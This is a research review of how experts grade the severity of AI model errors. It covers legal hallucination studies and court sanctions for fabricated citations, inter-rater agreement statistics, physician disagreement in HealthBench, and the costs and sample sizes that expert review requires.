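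The agents hallucinated at least once in 89.0% to 98.7% of their attempts. These rates are high partly because Zhou and colleagues kept multiple-choice and similar closed questions only if six other models had failed them on all four tries. They also found that agents often reached the right answer for the wrong reasons, which matters more in law than in many fields because a lawyer has to give the court the reasons too.

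*HalluDetect* (2025), a study of a legal chatbot, uses a scale intended to grade errors by their consequences. The top level, "critical", includes inventing a legal process, misrepresenting which jurisdiction's law applies, and sending someone to the wrong body to file a complaint. Plausible but wrong compensation limits and slightly wrong phone numbers are one level down. These levels suit the chatbot's likely users, because someone who complains to the wrong office may lose weeks.

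But the scale mixes consequences with a rule about sources. Anything missing from the chatbot's source material, such as the name or phone number of a government office, also goes in the top level, even if it is general knowledge. A correct phone number could get a worse grade than a wrong one. The grades also aren't expert judgements, since the scale appears in instructions to a model.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but don't grade severity or measure how likely someone is to catch the failure. Curran and colleagues come closest to grading severity, and Liu and colleagues measured how well models, but not lawyers, detect failures. Otherwise the criticism seems fair.

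### Court sanctions as observed consequences

Law has a public record of what happened after an error, which the clinical studies lack. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Williams had already given a higher figure, over 2,293, in July 2026, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

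Many of these entries record only a warning. Vaquill counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These payments include other parties' legal fees as well as fines.

The harshest outcomes can fall on the client. In February 2026, Judge Failla entered default judgment against a company in a trademark case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, so the company lost without a decision on the merits. Its lawyer had filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. When asked to explain, the lawyer filed a response with a false quotation, and then a proposed reply brief with another nonexistent case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the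 client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

The nonexistent case in the reply brief was a garbled version of a real New York decision on the same statute. The parties had cited that decision correctly in earlier filings, and fixing the error would have changed the argument very little. The error was minor by the test used for clinical notes, but the judge took it as further proof that the lawyer had learned nothing.

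Failla weighed harm to the other parties along with four factors that don't measure damage: bad faith, a pattern of misconduct, whether the lawyer had corrected the errors, and whether more errors were likely. Lebovits reports that courts commonly consider the effect on the case, but also contrition, prompt correction and repetition after a warning. Because sanctions depend so much on what the lawyer did after the original error, they are a poor guide to how serious it was.

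The number of errors is also a poor guide to the sanction. Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer over 19 invented decisions and referred the matter to the Barcelona bar, according to Charlotin. A Florida court fined a lawyer and referred the lawyer to the bar over at least 46 hallucinations, as Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports. The three filings in *Flycatcher* contained only about 25 false citations and quotations, but the client lost the whole case as a sanction.

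Some clients lose nothing when their lawyers file briefs containing hallucinations. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose brief contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. A clerk had caught others in an earlier draft, and the lawyer had asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that Charlotin told AFP some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

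The damage to a lawyer's standing can outlast the case. One federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes how another court ordered a lawyer to file its sanctions opinion in all of the lawyer's cases for 12 months, so every judge the lawyer appeared before would see it.

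Orders to pay the other side's legal fees are probably a better measure of damage than fines, because they are based on the hours people spent dealing with the errors. In what appears to be a later order in *Flycatcher*, the lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In another case on the UIC Law Library's list, the fees came to more than $47,000, and neither figure includes the judge's time.

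Removing a false citation doesn't always remove the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing didn't exist and deleted the quotation marks. The inaccurate account of the cases stayed in, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. In the tenant's brief, this would be like deleting the eviction case but keeping the claim for double payment.

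### Errors that never reach a judge

The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Williams cites a study that ran detection software on 1,600 federal civil complaints. The software flagged AI-generated text in about 18% of those from 2026, up from roughly 1% in 2023. Such software misses some AI-generated text and wrongly flags some human writing, but clearly many more people use AI than have been caught misusing it.

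The record also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. A judge can quickly establish that a case doesn't exist, but if a tenant misses a 30-day appeal deadline because a chatbot said it was 60 days, there may never be a decision that mentions AI. Missing the deadline is arguably the worst outcome in this section for an ordinary person.

People without lawyers are the most exposed to hallucinations. They account for 885 of the US entries in Vaquill's count, more than lawyers do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they write the prompts most likely to cause model errors and are the least able to notice those errors. The same error could therefore deserve a higher severity grade in a public chatbot than in a law firm's research tool, where someone should look up the statute before acting.

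### Money and machinery

None of these legal studies had accountants, financial analysts or engineers grade a model's errors, so their rates are weak evidence about accounting, finance or engineering. Grading errors is also a somewhat different problem there.

Financial harm can be measured in money. If a model summarises a $10 million loan and changes the interest rate from 4.5% to 5.4%, it overstates the interest by $90,000 a year. A reviewer can add that figure to other losses or multiply it by a probability, which isn't possible with labels like "moderate" and "severe". Auditors also have a concept similar to a major error. They call a misstatement *material* if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

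Business impact levels such as low, medium and high are useful when nobody can calculate the loss. But raters need to say whose loss they are grading, because $90,000 might be low impact for a bank and ruinous for a small borrower. An error that overstates what the borrower owes might even look harmless to the bank.

In failure modes and effects analysis, a long-standing method, engineers list the ways something can fail and ask how often each failure happens, how bad it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. A risk matrix leaves out the third question. Williams holds that lawyers need evidence on all three questions about AI tools.

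For example, a model might write a maintenance instruction with the wrong part number and the wrong tightening force for a bolt. The mechanic will probably notice the wrong part number when the part doesn't fit. A loose bolt can look normal until it fails, so the wrong force is more dangerous even if the model makes both errors equally often.

In law, the severity of an error also depends on who catches it. A lawyer who finds an invented case before filing loses only a few minutes, but if the other side finds it afterwards, the discovery harms the lawyer. An ordinary failure analysis would give invented cases a lower priority because they are easy to detect, but after filing, being easy to detect makes sanctions more likely.

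### What carries over from medicine

The most useful question to borrow from clinical review is whether the next person would do something different because of the error. For the tenant's brief, a reviewer could ask whether the court would rule differently, or whether the client would sue, settle or miss a deadline. The wrong deposit rule and the false holding would both be major. The invented case usually wouldn't be, so a legal review probably needs a separate grade for the harm to the lawyer and the filing if someone exposed the error.

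A shared harm scale is harder to carry over from medicine to law. The WHO classes work across hospitals because a stomach bleed is much the same injury everywhere. Legal losses include money, a home, custody of a child, and years in prison, and existing legal scales don't try to rank them. Ratings of "major" in Curran's study and "critical" in *HalluDetect* can't be pooled, because the first is based on accuracy and the second partly on where the information came from.

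Hospitals also have reviewers who search records for harm whether or not anyone has complained, whereas court decisions about AI mostly begin with someone noticing a problem. The nearest legal equivalent would be to draw a random sample of filings, check every citation, and grade what each error could have changed. Filings from before language models could provide a baseline for human error. Liu and colleagues ran their citation checker on briefs from that period and found several errors there too.

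Omissions would still take a lot of work to find. A doctor can check a visit summary against the transcript for anything the model left out, but a lawyer checking a brief has no such transcript. Williams points out that a lawyer can discover that a brief has missed a controlling case only by doing the research again.

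## How far experts agree on severity, and why they differ

A severity grade is of little use if another qualified reviewer would have chosen a different one. Most studies that measure agreement between reviewers find that it is moderate, but few measure agreement on severity. They usually measure agreement on whether something is an error or how good an answer is, and two doctors can agree that a sentence is wrong but disagree about whether it could kill someone. Researchers also report agreement using half a dozen different statistics, which can give very different values for the same grades.

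### The formulas

If two physicians sort 100 errors into major and minor and match on 80, their raw agreement, written $p_o$, is 0.80.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ is the share of items to which the first reviewer gave grade $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the second reviewer's share. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what they would reach if each assigned grades at random in those proportions. If both physicians call half of the errors major, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

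Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so "severe" against "death" counts as much as "none" against "death". Weighted kappa gives larger gaps a larger penalty $w_{ij}$:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{1i}\,p_{2j}}$$

The term $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first reviewer graded $i$ and the second graded $j$. The penalty is usually the distance between the grades (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). On the five WHO harm classes, the penalty for a disagreement between "severe" and "death" is 1 with either weighting, while the penalty for one between "none" and "death" is 4 with linear weights and 16 with quadratic weights.

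Three other statistics come up often:

- *Krippendorff's alpha* suits reviews with more than two reviewers, or in which not everyone graded every item.
- The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) suits numerical scores, and is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between items.
- *Gwet's AC1* suits data in which nearly every item gets the same grade, where kappa can be low despite very few disagreements. (AC2 is the weighted version.)

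### When major errors are rare

In severity review, nearly every sentence does get the same grade, because most sentences are fine. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 sentences and each marks 10 as major errors, with five sentences on both lists:

| | Second reviewer: major | Second reviewer: not major |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: major | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer: not major | 5 | 985 |

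The two experts agree on 990 of 1,000 sentences, so raw agreement is 99%. Expected agreement is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so kappa is 0.0098/0.0198 = 0.49. AC1 uses the same formula but takes expected agreement to be $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of sentences marked major. Here that is 0.0198, so AC1 is 0.99.

These figures answer different questions:

| Question | Figure | Value |
|---|---|---|
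| How often do the reviewers give a random sentence the same verdict? | Raw agreement | 99% |
| How far do they get from random marking towards perfect agreement? | Kappa | 0.49 |
| How far do they get if one assumes that luck explains little when one grade dominates? | AC1 | 0.99 |
| When one reviewer marks a major error, how often does the other mark it too? | Agreement on major errors | 50% |

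A hospital deciding whether to trust a list of major errors needs the last figure, because raw agreement and AC1 barely depend on the major errors. If the two lists had no sentence in common, raw agreement would still be 98% and AC1 0.98, while kappa would fall to just below zero.

One drawback of kappa is that it depends on how common errors are. If each reviewer had marked 300 sentences, with 295 in common, they would still disagree on ten sentences, but kappa would be 0.98. Kappas therefore aren't comparable between a scribe that makes many errors and one that makes few. Kappa is also unstable when reviewers mark few sentences. In the original example, one more shared sentence would raise it from 0.49 to 0.60. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by publishing the four counts in the first table, so that readers could calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

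In Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic audit, a kappa of 1.00 rested on just three to six events, which is too few to show that reviewers reliably agree. If a second reviewer had a 70% chance of confirming each event, the two reviewers would still agree on all three events about a third of the time, and on all six about 12% of the time.

In Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MedCaseAgent*, kappa doesn't exist. Their system writes case reports about rare diseases, and clinicians and a model grader checked the reports for hallucinations in 30 paired assessments. Both passed the report every time. Expected agreement is then 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. Raw agreement was a perfect 30 out of 30, but nobody learned whether either side would have noticed a hallucination. (The 30 assessments covered only ten patients' cases.)

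Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, measured agreement with AC2 instead of kappa. Two experts with doctorates in tax law rated a model's extracts from Italian tax judgments from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to between 64% and 100% of the items, depending on the part of the extract, and AC2 was never below 0.93. On one part, the outcome of the dispute, both gave all 28 items a 5. The choice of AC2 is defensible, since kappa is unreliable when nearly all scores are 4 or 5. But high agreement on good extracts is little evidence of how the experts would grade a bad one.

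The same two experts agreed less when they listed the legal issues in 20 judgments themselves, before looking at the model's output. One listed 47 issues and the other 37, and all 37 were on the longer list. Their agreement was 2 × 37/(47 + 37) = 88% by the measure in the last row of the table. This is still very good, but the experts had first worked through 20 other judgments and written their guidelines together.

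### Agreement on errors and agreement on severity

In Deschepper and colleagues' study, 31 clinicians checked summaries of discharge letters for errors. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists compared clinical notes with versions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten for patients and marked the errors the rewriting had introduced. Neither study's agreement figure measures agreement on how harmful the errors were.

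*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* gives the clearest figures for severity. The researchers wrote bad next steps, of the kind an inexperienced doctor might propose, to see whether models would repeat them. Two clinicians independently graded the potential harm of 114 of these steps, rather than of model output, using the WHO classes.

In law, experts have given graded scores for things other than severity. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), lawyers, law graduates and law students read 120 model-written descriptions of fictional AI systems and scored how likely each was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. In *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), three legal experts marked 50 answers to law exam questions.

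| Question | Reviewers and material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an error? | 31 clinicians, 30 summaries of discharge letters | Median kappa between pairs 0.36; for hallucinations, multi-reviewer kappa 0.235 |
| Is it an error? | 3 psychiatrists, rewritten psychiatric notes | Alpha 0.64 |
| How severe is it? | 2 clinicians, 114 harmful next steps | Raw 78.1%; kappa 0.72; weighted kappa 0.81 (linear) or 0.88 (quadratic) |
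| How compliant is it, from 1 to 5? | 3 legal experts per description, 120 descriptions | Alpha 0.651 |
| How good is it, from 0 to 10? | 3 legal experts, 50 exam answers | Quadratic weighted kappa 0.49 |

The severity raters agreed more than the experts who judged whether something was an error, probably because they had an easier job and not because experts generally agree better on severity. They were given a list of bad ideas, so they didn't have to find any themselves, and they rated only 13 of all 259 steps harmless. They also had written definitions of each class and the full published case.

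The two clinicians also spread their grades over the five classes, which kept chance agreement down to about 23%. They disagreed on 25 of the 114 steps, but kappa rose from 0.72 to 0.88 under quadratic weights, which means that most of these disagreements were between neighbouring classes. The grades are therefore more reliable for separating trivial errors from dangerous ones than for counting severe errors, because moderate and severe are neighbouring classes.

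The exam markers, by contrast, probably agreed more on which answers were better than on what score an answer deserved. Their scores had a correlation of 0.70, noticeably higher than their weighted kappa, and differed by 1.95 points on average. If one marker is always two points harsher than another, kappa falls but the correlation doesn't. Severity review usually needs agreement on the score itself, because "severe" is supposed to mean the same thing whichever reviewer uses it.

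The psychiatrists' alpha of 0.64 is just below 0.67, a commonly recommended minimum. The three had developed the list of error types together, so outsiders might well have agreed less. In one of their examples, seeing the error takes expert knowledge. A psychiatrist's note said "No suicidality", and the model wrote that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". To a psychiatrist, suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour, which the note had ruled out and the model's sentence leaves out. Most readers would accept the sentence as a paraphrase.

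### One clinician or thirty-one

Deschepper and colleagues report a median kappa of 0.36 and an ICC of 0.945, so agreement among the clinicians looks weak by the first measure and almost perfect by the second. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the many questions about layout, which nearly everyone answered "yes".

Averaging looks like a better explanation. An ICC can describe the answers of one reviewer or the average answer of the whole group, and the Spearman–Brown formula links the two:

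$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of one reviewer and $R_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers. With $r = 0.36$ and $k = 31$ clinicians, the formula gives 0.946, almost exactly the published ICC. It also closely matches the published result for the questions about content alone. For whether an item was right, the multi-reviewer kappa is 0.24, from which the formula gives 0.907, compared with the published 0.908.

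So the average of the 31 clinicians' ratings is very reliable, even though a single clinician's rating is not. Reviews with two or three clinicians are far more common, and their average ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.53 with two clinicians or 0.63 with three.

In the study, clinicians chose "hallucination" for 3.1% of their answers about content, and the kappa for that answer was 0.235. These figures imply that when one clinician reported a hallucination, another clinician reviewing the same item did so only about 26% of the time.

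Clinicians agreed least on the medication section, partly because they interpreted the model's instruction to "show temporary medication" differently. In another case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the model described it as unchanged. Some clinicians called this a hallucination because no discharge entry supported it. Others presumably thought the patient was still taking it because nobody had mentioned stopping it.

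### Why physicians split: the HealthBench study

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to find out where such disagreement comes from. HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Physicians label a written criterion, such as one about emergency referrals, as either "met" or "not met" by a model's answer.

The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. A "case" is one answer to one conversation, judged on one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which were judged by exactly two physicians. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, and two who answered at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, much the same as in the discharge-letter study.

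Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the labels, a measure of how much they differ from one another, into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others across the board |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

The paper treats the residual as noise in the physicians' judgements, but part of it comes from real differences between good and bad answers, which physicians often agree about. The two can be roughly separated, because with yes-or-no labels the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. That rate is 0.22, so disagreement accounts for 0.11 of a total variance of 0.18, or about 61%. About 23 of the residual's 82 percentage points therefore come from differences between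 answers that physicians agreed on.

The main finding still holds after the correction. General strictness accounts for 2.4 of about 61 points, or 4% of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out, which lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

Most other factors explained little more of the disagreement. The criterion being graded explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They disagreed slightly more often on criteria with more evaluative wording. The rate of disagreement did not differ clearly between medical specialties. Physicians also seemed to agree no more often within their own field, though the researchers had to guess each physician's field from the cases they had graded.

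The researchers also could not predict which cases would be contested. A statistical model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion did slightly better than chance, and one that used the meaning of the text did no better. Physicians agreed more on clearly good or bad answers than on borderline ones, but this is partly true by definition, because the study used the same physicians' labels to judge how good an answer was.

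### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns two kinds of uncertainty, which physicians had tagged in some of the conversations in a separate exercise. They called uncertainty *reducible* if more context or clearer wording would settle it, and *irreducible* if medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to none |
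|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

True medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on whether physicians disagreed. Perhaps they can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement. If someone asks what to take for a headache and mentions no other medicines, one physician may picture a healthy 30-year-old while another pictures a patient on a blood thinner. They will then judge "take ibuprofen" differently, even though they agree on the medicine.

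Borgohain and Mariathas point out that the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That figure measures how well the tags predict an individual split, so it understates how much better information might help. If cases with reducible uncertainty had split as rarely as cases with none, the share of split cases in this set would have fallen from about 19% to 13%. That six-point drop is roughly a hundred times the drop from removing the seven outlying physicians in the full data.

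Six points is probably optimistic. Criteria about whether the model should have asked for more information had the highest rate of splits in the full data, at 30%, and they naturally come up when information is missing. Some of the effect may therefore be disagreement about when a chatbot should ask a question. Filling in the missing facts would remove that disagreement, but it would also stop the benchmark from testing whether the model asks for details that real patients often leave out.

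Some disagreements between physicians may be slips or changes of mind. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so the study can't separate these from lasting differences of opinion. It cites a test by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Showing reviewers a few items twice would reveal how much of their disagreement with colleagues comes from their own inconsistency.

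### Better cases or milder graders

The HealthBench results suggest that review designers should work on the cases before worrying about harsh graders. A reviewer checking a visit summary should have the transcript and the patient's medication list, and should know whether the summary is for the patient or for another doctor. The discharge-letter study suggests that the instructions need similar attention, since an unclear phrase like "temporary medication" creates disagreement unrelated to the model.

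However, the HealthBench labels were "met" and "not met", not grades of severity, and the advice about harsh graders may not carry over. *AIReg-Bench* found nearly the opposite. Two of its six legal experts had strong and opposite leanings. One scored about 0.9 points low on the five-point scale and the other 0.6 points high. Without these two, alpha would rise from 0.651 to 0.786. (Marino and colleagues kept them in, to avoid choosing their data after seeing the results.)

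The difference in panel size could partly explain this, since two unusual reviewers are a third of a panel of six, while seven out of 186 have little effect. The scale probably matters too. On a yes-or-no question, a strict physician gives a different label only in borderline cases, but on a five-point scale a strict reviewer can rate almost everything one point harsher. Severity scales have several levels and severity panels are usually small, so they resemble *AIReg-Bench* more than HealthBench.

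A severity review should check whether some reviewers consistently grade more harshly or leniently than others, ideally before the real grading starts. The reviewers could all grade the same 20 errors, compare their average grades and discuss the largest gaps. This is easier than excluding someone afterwards, and it can show that the harsh grader was right. If one pharmacist rates every interaction with blood thinners as severe and three general practitioners disagree, the pharmacist may know something they don't.

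### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Reviewers of hospital records are prone to it because the record usually contains the outcome. If a patient on a blood thinner is wrongly told to take ibuprofen, a doctor who reads that the patient had a brain bleed will probably judge the instruction more harshly than one who reads that the patient was fine.

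Reviewers of model output usually have no outcome that could sway them, but there are exceptions. The clinicians who graded the 114 harmful next steps had read the full case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, including the final diagnosis, which the imaginary doctor proposing those steps didn't know. Sending a patient with chest pain home with an antacid, for example, looks much worse to a reader who knows that the patient was having a heart attack. Knowing the diagnosis may also have made the two raters agree more, which could account for part of their kappa of 0.72. The study didn't collect grades from anyone who hadn't seen the diagnosis, so the size of the effect is unknown.

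Knowing the diagnosis can help reviewers grade severity, because the harm from a wrong step depends on what the patient has. But it causes a problem when a developer treats the grade for one patient as a grade for the advice in general. Most people who get an antacid for chest pain may only have indigestion, and a review of the advice should count them too. Reviewers could grade each step before they see the diagnosis and again afterwards, and report both grades.

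Reviewers can disagree even when they know the outcome, as the Med-PaLM researchers noted. They can see how the patient fared, but not how much of that was due to the error and how much to the illness.

### Turning several grades into one

Reviewers will still disagree after all this, and most studies need a single grade for each error. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, of which 50 are truly severe. Each reviewer recognises a severe error 80% of the time and mistakes 5% of the others for severe. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent:

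| Rule | Truly severe errors graded severe (of 50) | Other errors graded severe (of 950) | Total graded severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Most severe of three grades | 50 | 135 | 185 |
| Majority of three | 45 | 7 | 52 |
| All three must agree | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The same three reviewers' grades can show that 2.6% or 18.5% of errors are severe, depending on how their grades are combined. Taking the most severe grade finds almost all the severe errors but also produces 135 false alarms that someone has to sort through. Requiring unanimity, as NOHARM does for its severe tier, avoids the false alarms but misses about half of the severe errors. Majority voting does best here, but real reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which could make it less accurate in practice.

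*Clinician input steers AI* used the more severe label whenever two clinicians disagreed, but only 114 of the 259 steps had two clinicians. The rest kept a single clinician's label. If each clinician was the harsher one in about half of the disagreements, the rule raised roughly 11% of the double-graded labels above what one clinician would have given. The effect is small, but it means that single-graded and double-graded labels aren't quite equivalent. A review that uses this rule should apply it to every item or to none.

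A median, like an average, can hide one expert's warning. Marino and colleagues compared models' scores with the median of three experts' scores. For one credit-scoring system, the experts gave compliance scores of 1, 5 and 5, the widest split in the dataset. The median is 5, so a model that rated the system fully compliant would match it exactly, even though one expert thought the system very probably broke the law.

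Discussion can uncover a slip or a fact that one reviewer missed, which no formula can do. The psychiatrists in Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues settled their differences this way. But the final grades then look unanimous, and a reader can't tell whether a reviewer changed a grade because of the evidence or because a senior colleague was in the room. Recording grades before the discussion, as these psychiatrists did for the agreement check, at least preserves the original disagreement. Letting a senior reviewer decide alone, as in CREOLA, is quicker, but every contested grade then reflects one person's view of severity.

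Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the full spread of labels instead of settling on one, so that a benchmark can separate wrong answers from answers that only a minority of physicians would accept. For severity, this would mean reporting "two moderate, one severe" instead of "moderate". A hospital could then look up every error that any reviewer graded severe, and a developer could check whether a new model's improvement depends on the contested cases.

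The spread of grades is less informative when fewer people review a case. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two physicians, so a disagreement there is a one-to-one tie, and nobody can tell which physician holds the unusual view. A spread also doesn't show why the grades differ. "Moderate, moderate, severe" could mean that one reviewer expected a worse outcome, knew about a drug interaction or selected the wrong grade by mistake, so each grade needs a short written reason. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model, which usually requires applying one of the rules in the table.

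## What expert review costs and how to spend a limited budget

Experts' time is usually the largest cost of a review. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, physicians cost about 860,000 yen (over $5,000), while access to commercial models cost about $60. The budget for expert time also limits what a review can show. Finding the common errors in a bad AI scribe costs a few hundred pounds, but showing that a good scribe almost never makes a dangerous error costs tens of thousands.

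### Fees and review times

Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note. They don't report how long each review took, but a doctor had to go through about 29 sentences in the note and 110 in the transcript. To earn £30 an hour, a doctor would have to finish each note in ten minutes, which allows about four seconds per sentence.

Hourly rates for expert reviewers vary widely. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of models' triage advice, paid US physicians $200 an hour and physicians elsewhere $125. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hired six physicians through the freelance platform Upwork for $25 an hour. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, paid physicians 5 taka per rating. Each rating took about a minute, so they earned about 300 taka (roughly $2.50) an hour, slightly less than a newly hired government doctor in Bangladesh. Norman and colleagues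 put expert consulting at several hundred dollars an hour but give no source.

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), clinicians took ten minutes on average to score a model's summary of a patient's earlier visits. Writing the criteria for a review takes longer than applying them. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing rubrics for judging an AI scribe's notes.

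| Task | Pay | Minutes per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a consultation note (Asgari and colleagues) | £5 a note | Not reported | £5 |
| Grade an answer as a whole (Bologna and colleagues) | $25 an hour | 4.0 | $1.66 |
| Grade up to six of its sentences one by one (Bologna and colleagues) | $25 an hour | 7.7 | $3.19 |
| Review a test case (*JHealthBench-L*) | About 10,750 yen an hour | 15 (planned) | About 2,700 yen |
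| Write a rubric (Shah and colleagues) | $100 an hour | 17.7 | $29.50 |

Some studies report a flat fee but not how long the work took. *ProMedical* (2026) paid physicians $4 per item, which buys almost ten minutes of work at the Upwork rate and 72 seconds at $200 an hour.

### The price of one severe error

If each of the two doctors who checked a CREOLA note received £5, reviewing the 450 notes would have cost £4,500. The doctors found 84 major hallucinations, at about £54 each. They also found 286 major omissions, so the cost per major error of either kind would have been about £12. Neither figure includes the time of the senior clinicians who settled disagreements.

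The cost of finding each major hallucination depends heavily on how often the system produces them. In tests by Asgari and colleagues, one workflow produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while one of the best prompts produced only one in 25 notes. Doctors were paid £250 to review each set, so each major hallucination cost £10 to find in the first set and £250 in the second. Developers should therefore expect to pay more for each error they find once they have fixed the common ones.

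### When no errors turn up

Suppose clinicians read $n$ notes and find no severe errors. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even 450 clean notes, as many as in the whole CREOLA study, would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 150. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean notes, or £30,000 with two doctors at £5 each. If the doctors do find a severe error, they need to read more:

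| Severe errors found | Notes needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | £30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | £47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | £63,000 |

A scribe that meets the target can still easily fail this test. With a true rate of 1 in 2,000, it has only about a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean notes, so the developer should budget for more than the minimum.

Slightly different versions of the same case, like the variants in NOHARM, are cheaper than new cases but add much less information. For $m$ versions whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent cases they are worth is

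$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 for NOHARM. At those correlations, its 1,100 items (100 cases in 11 versions each) provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases.

### More reviewers or more notes

A budget for 300 readings can buy one opinion on each of 300 notes or three on each of 100. Averaging three opinions makes each grade more reliable. If one reviewer's reliability is $r = 0.43$, the Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section gives 0.69 for the average of three reviewers and 0.79 for five. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the 0.43, but it seems to describe the average of two clinicians. If so, a single clinician's reliability would be about 0.27.

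| Reviewers | $r = 0.43$ | $r = 0.27$ | $r = 0.103$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The last column uses a reliability figure from *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), in which raters judged whether simulated consultations were free of made-up content. At that reliability, a hospital would need 35 reviewers per consultation to raise it to 0.8. Reliability was low on all the yes-or-no safety questions, and on several of them nearly every consultation passed. When a sample contains so few failures, adding reviewers mostly confirms the passes and can't show how the system fails.

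More notes are usually the better purchase if the aim is to estimate an average. Taking the variance of one reviewer's grades as 1, the variance of the estimated average over $n$ notes with $k$ reviewers each is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

With $r = 0.43$, three opinions on 100 notes give a margin of error 36% wider than one opinion on 300.

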